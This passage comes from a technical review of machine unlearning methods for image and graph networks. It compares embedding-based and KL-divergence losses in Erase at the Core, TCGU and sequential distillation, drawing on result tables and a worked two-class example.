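Here the columns of F are the embeddings of the forgotten photos, and the columns of U are the main directions of the retained photos' embeddings. Dimensional alignment (DA) is 1 if the forgotten embeddings lie entirely in those directions and 0 if they are perpendicular to them. For a single forgotten photo at (3, 4) and one main direction, (1, 0), DA is 0.6. The loss is −DA, which, unlike MSE, does not set a separate target for each photo.

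The second term is the KL divergence on the same forget photos. Its target is renormalised as in DELETE, but computed from the student's current output instead of the original model's. The published formula puts the student's distribution first, which would make the loss infinite. The code presumably puts the target first, which makes the loss −log(1 − q), where q is the student's probability for the forgotten class. This term lowers that probability, and the embedding term determines where the photos' embeddings move.

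Training alternates between an epoch of forgetting with both loss terms and an epoch of ordinary training on retained photos, because doing both at the same time could make the terms interfere with each other. The method uses only as many retained photos as forgotten ones.

The table shows how well a linear probe recognised each group of test photos from the embeddings, averaged over five choices of forgotten class:

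| Model | DA | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Embedding term only | 0.76 | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| KL only | 0.67 | 71.1% | 92.3% |
| Both | 0.79 | 66.4% | 92.3% |
| Retrained | 0.79 | 65.4% | 92.1% |

The gap to the retrained model on the forgotten class was 1.0 point with both terms, compared with 4.2 with the embedding term alone and 5.7 with KL alone. The DA scores are weaker evidence, since the embedding term directly trains the student to raise DA.

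Both terms push the student to forget, so the combination may have done better partly because it pushed harder. A version with twice the weight on one term would have tested this. Harder pushing is a less likely explanation for the last column, because the embedding term alone lowered the score on the other classes by about a point and adding KL restored it.

The combination didn't match the retrained model on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 37.0% of the forgotten class after unlearning and 50.8% after retraining, so the student overshot by about 14 points. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were close, at 26.0% and 24.0%. The ablation covers only CIFAR-10, so it's unclear which term caused the overshoot.

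### Embeddings on the forget set, labels on the retain set

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, use one kind of loss on each set, and apply both at several depths of the network. They attach a small extra network to each intermediate stage of a ResNet-50 classifier, which turns that stage's output into an embedding and a prediction. The retain loss is cross-entropy on the true labels, not KL. At each stage l, the forget loss is

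Loss_forget = −(1/τ) · average of ( z_i · z_j )

The average runs over all pairs of a forgotten photo i and a retained photo j, z is an embedding rescaled to length 1, and τ is a temperature. Deeper stages get more weight.

Nothing in this loss pushes embeddings apart, although Lee, Kim and Kim call it contrastive. For vectors of length 1, it equals the average squared distance between the forgotten and retained embeddings, divided by 2τ, minus a constant. It is therefore a form of squared error with the retained embeddings as targets. Squared error against many targets is smallest at their average, so the loss pulls the embeddings of all forgotten photos towards roughly the same direction. This is closer to RMU's single vector than to a retrained model, which spreads unfamiliar photos among the classes they resemble.

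They tested the method by forgetting 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. IDI, the index from Jeon and colleagues, is 0 when the unlearned model's inner layers contain as much information about the forgotten classes as the retrained model's do. The last column shows centred kernel alignment, which compares two models' embeddings of the forgotten photos and is 100 when the embeddings have the same structure.

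| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, other classes | IDI | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 1.00 | 100 |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.6% | 0 | 86.2 |
| DELETE (KL on outputs) | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.73 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning, one layer | 0% | 75.5% | 0.40 | 69.5 |
| Erase at the Core, several layers | 0% | 73.8% | 0.05 | 38.7 |

Covering several layers greatly improved the student's IDI, bringing it very close to the retrained model's. However, the student's accuracy on the other classes was 3.8 points lower than the retrained model's, while DELETE's was only 0.4 points lower.

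Lee, Kim and Kim also count a lower similarity to the original model as better, which is hard to accept when the retrained model scores 86.2. Measured against that score, their student is 47 points too far from the original, while DELETE is only 11 points too close. The student's embeddings seem to have lost a lot of structure that a retrained model would have kept, along with the information about the forgotten classes. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the forget loss from that of the retain loss, because both apply at every stage.

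### TCGU: a stand-in graph

Some deletion requests require the data to go immediately, so the unlearning method never gets to see it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TCGU*, deal with this by preparing a small artificial graph in advance:

1. Before any request, build an artificial graph with a few per cent as many nodes as the real one, using a feature term and an output term.
2. When somebody asks for a deletion, adjust the artificial graph to resemble what remains of the real one. The adjustment to the node features is a low-rank matrix, which limits how much can change.
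3. Train a new network from random weights on the adjusted graph.

The feature term averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, then takes the squared distance between the real and artificial graphs' class means and covariances. It differs from ordinary MSE because the artificial nodes have no individual counterparts to match. The output term is the cross-entropy of the original network on the artificial nodes, so it favours nodes that network classifies correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare this term to distillation, but it is not KL divergence. They drop it in step 2 because the original network learned from the deleted data.

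These are the results for a graph convolutional network after deleting 20% of the training nodes. Random guessing would again get an AUC of 0.5 on the membership attack.

| Version | Cora, accuracy | Cora, attack AUC | Computers, accuracy | Computers, attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature term | 44.4% | 0.523 | 55.1% | 0.517 |
| No output term | 62.1% | 0.519 | 58.5% | 0.514 |
| Both | 82.2% | 0.524 | 84.8% | 0.519 |
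| Retrained | 82.0% | 0.502 | 84.4% | – |

(Computers is a graph of products that Amazon's customers often buy together.)

Combining the losses improves only retention. Accuracy was at least 20 points higher with both terms, while the attack performed equally badly in every version. This makes sense because both terms mainly affect the quality of the artificial graph, and little information can leak from a network trained on a poor one. The new network also starts from random weights, so it can learn about the deleted nodes only through the artificial graph.

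The low-rank adjustment had more effect on forgetting. Without it, the attack's AUC on Cora rose from 0.524 to 0.588, and accuracy rose to 84.5%. An unrestricted adjustment apparently left more of the deleted data in the artificial graph.

Preparing the graph is slow. On Cora it took 44 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for retraining the network. Each deletion then took 2.1 seconds, so the method starts to save time at about the sixth deletion. On ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network, preparation and one deletion together took 332 seconds and retraining took 396, so the method saved time from the first deletion.

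### One loss after the other

Kim and colleagues tried the two losses in sequence in their compression experiments. A large network taught a middle-sized one, which then taught a small one, and each step could use a different loss. This was not an unlearning test, and the MSE was on logits, not embeddings. The table shows the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Training of the middle network | Training of the small network | Accuracy |
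|---|---|---|
| No middle network | MSE from the large network | 75.54% |
| Labels only | MSE | 75.58% |
| KL, T = 3 | KL, T = 3 | 74.52% |
| KL, T = 3 | MSE | 75.78% |
| MSE | KL, T = 3 | 74.83% |
| MSE | KL, T = 20 | 75.47% |
| MSE | MSE | 75.48% |

Distilling with KL and then MSE worked best, but it beat direct MSE by only 0.24 percentage points, or 24 of the 10,000 test photos. The loss used in the second step mattered more than the order. Every student that finished with MSE scored at least 75.48%, while those that finished with KL at T = 3 scored below 75%. The middle network trained with MSE was more accurate than the one trained with KL (79.03% versus 78.76%), but its MSE student did worse.

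In unlearning, the order could matter more, because one student would go through both stages and the second could undo the first. In the two-class example, suppose the student's embedding starts at (5, 0) and training moves it directly. MSE takes it to (2, 0), and KL then takes it to (1, 1), which gives each class 50%. KL alone would have taken it from (5, 0) to (2.5, 2.5). The outputs are the same, but the embeddings differ because KL changes only the difference between the two entries, so it keeps the sum that MSE set. In the opposite order, the student ends at (2, 0) and gives BMW 88%, the same result as MSE alone. A developer who cares about the final outputs should therefore probably finish with KL, though in a real network the KL stage could disturb embeddings that the first stage had set.

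UNDO comes closest to this sequence when it unlearns with RMU and then repairs the damaged copy with forward KL. This combination slowed relearning on Gemma-2-2B, but so did using KL in both stages.
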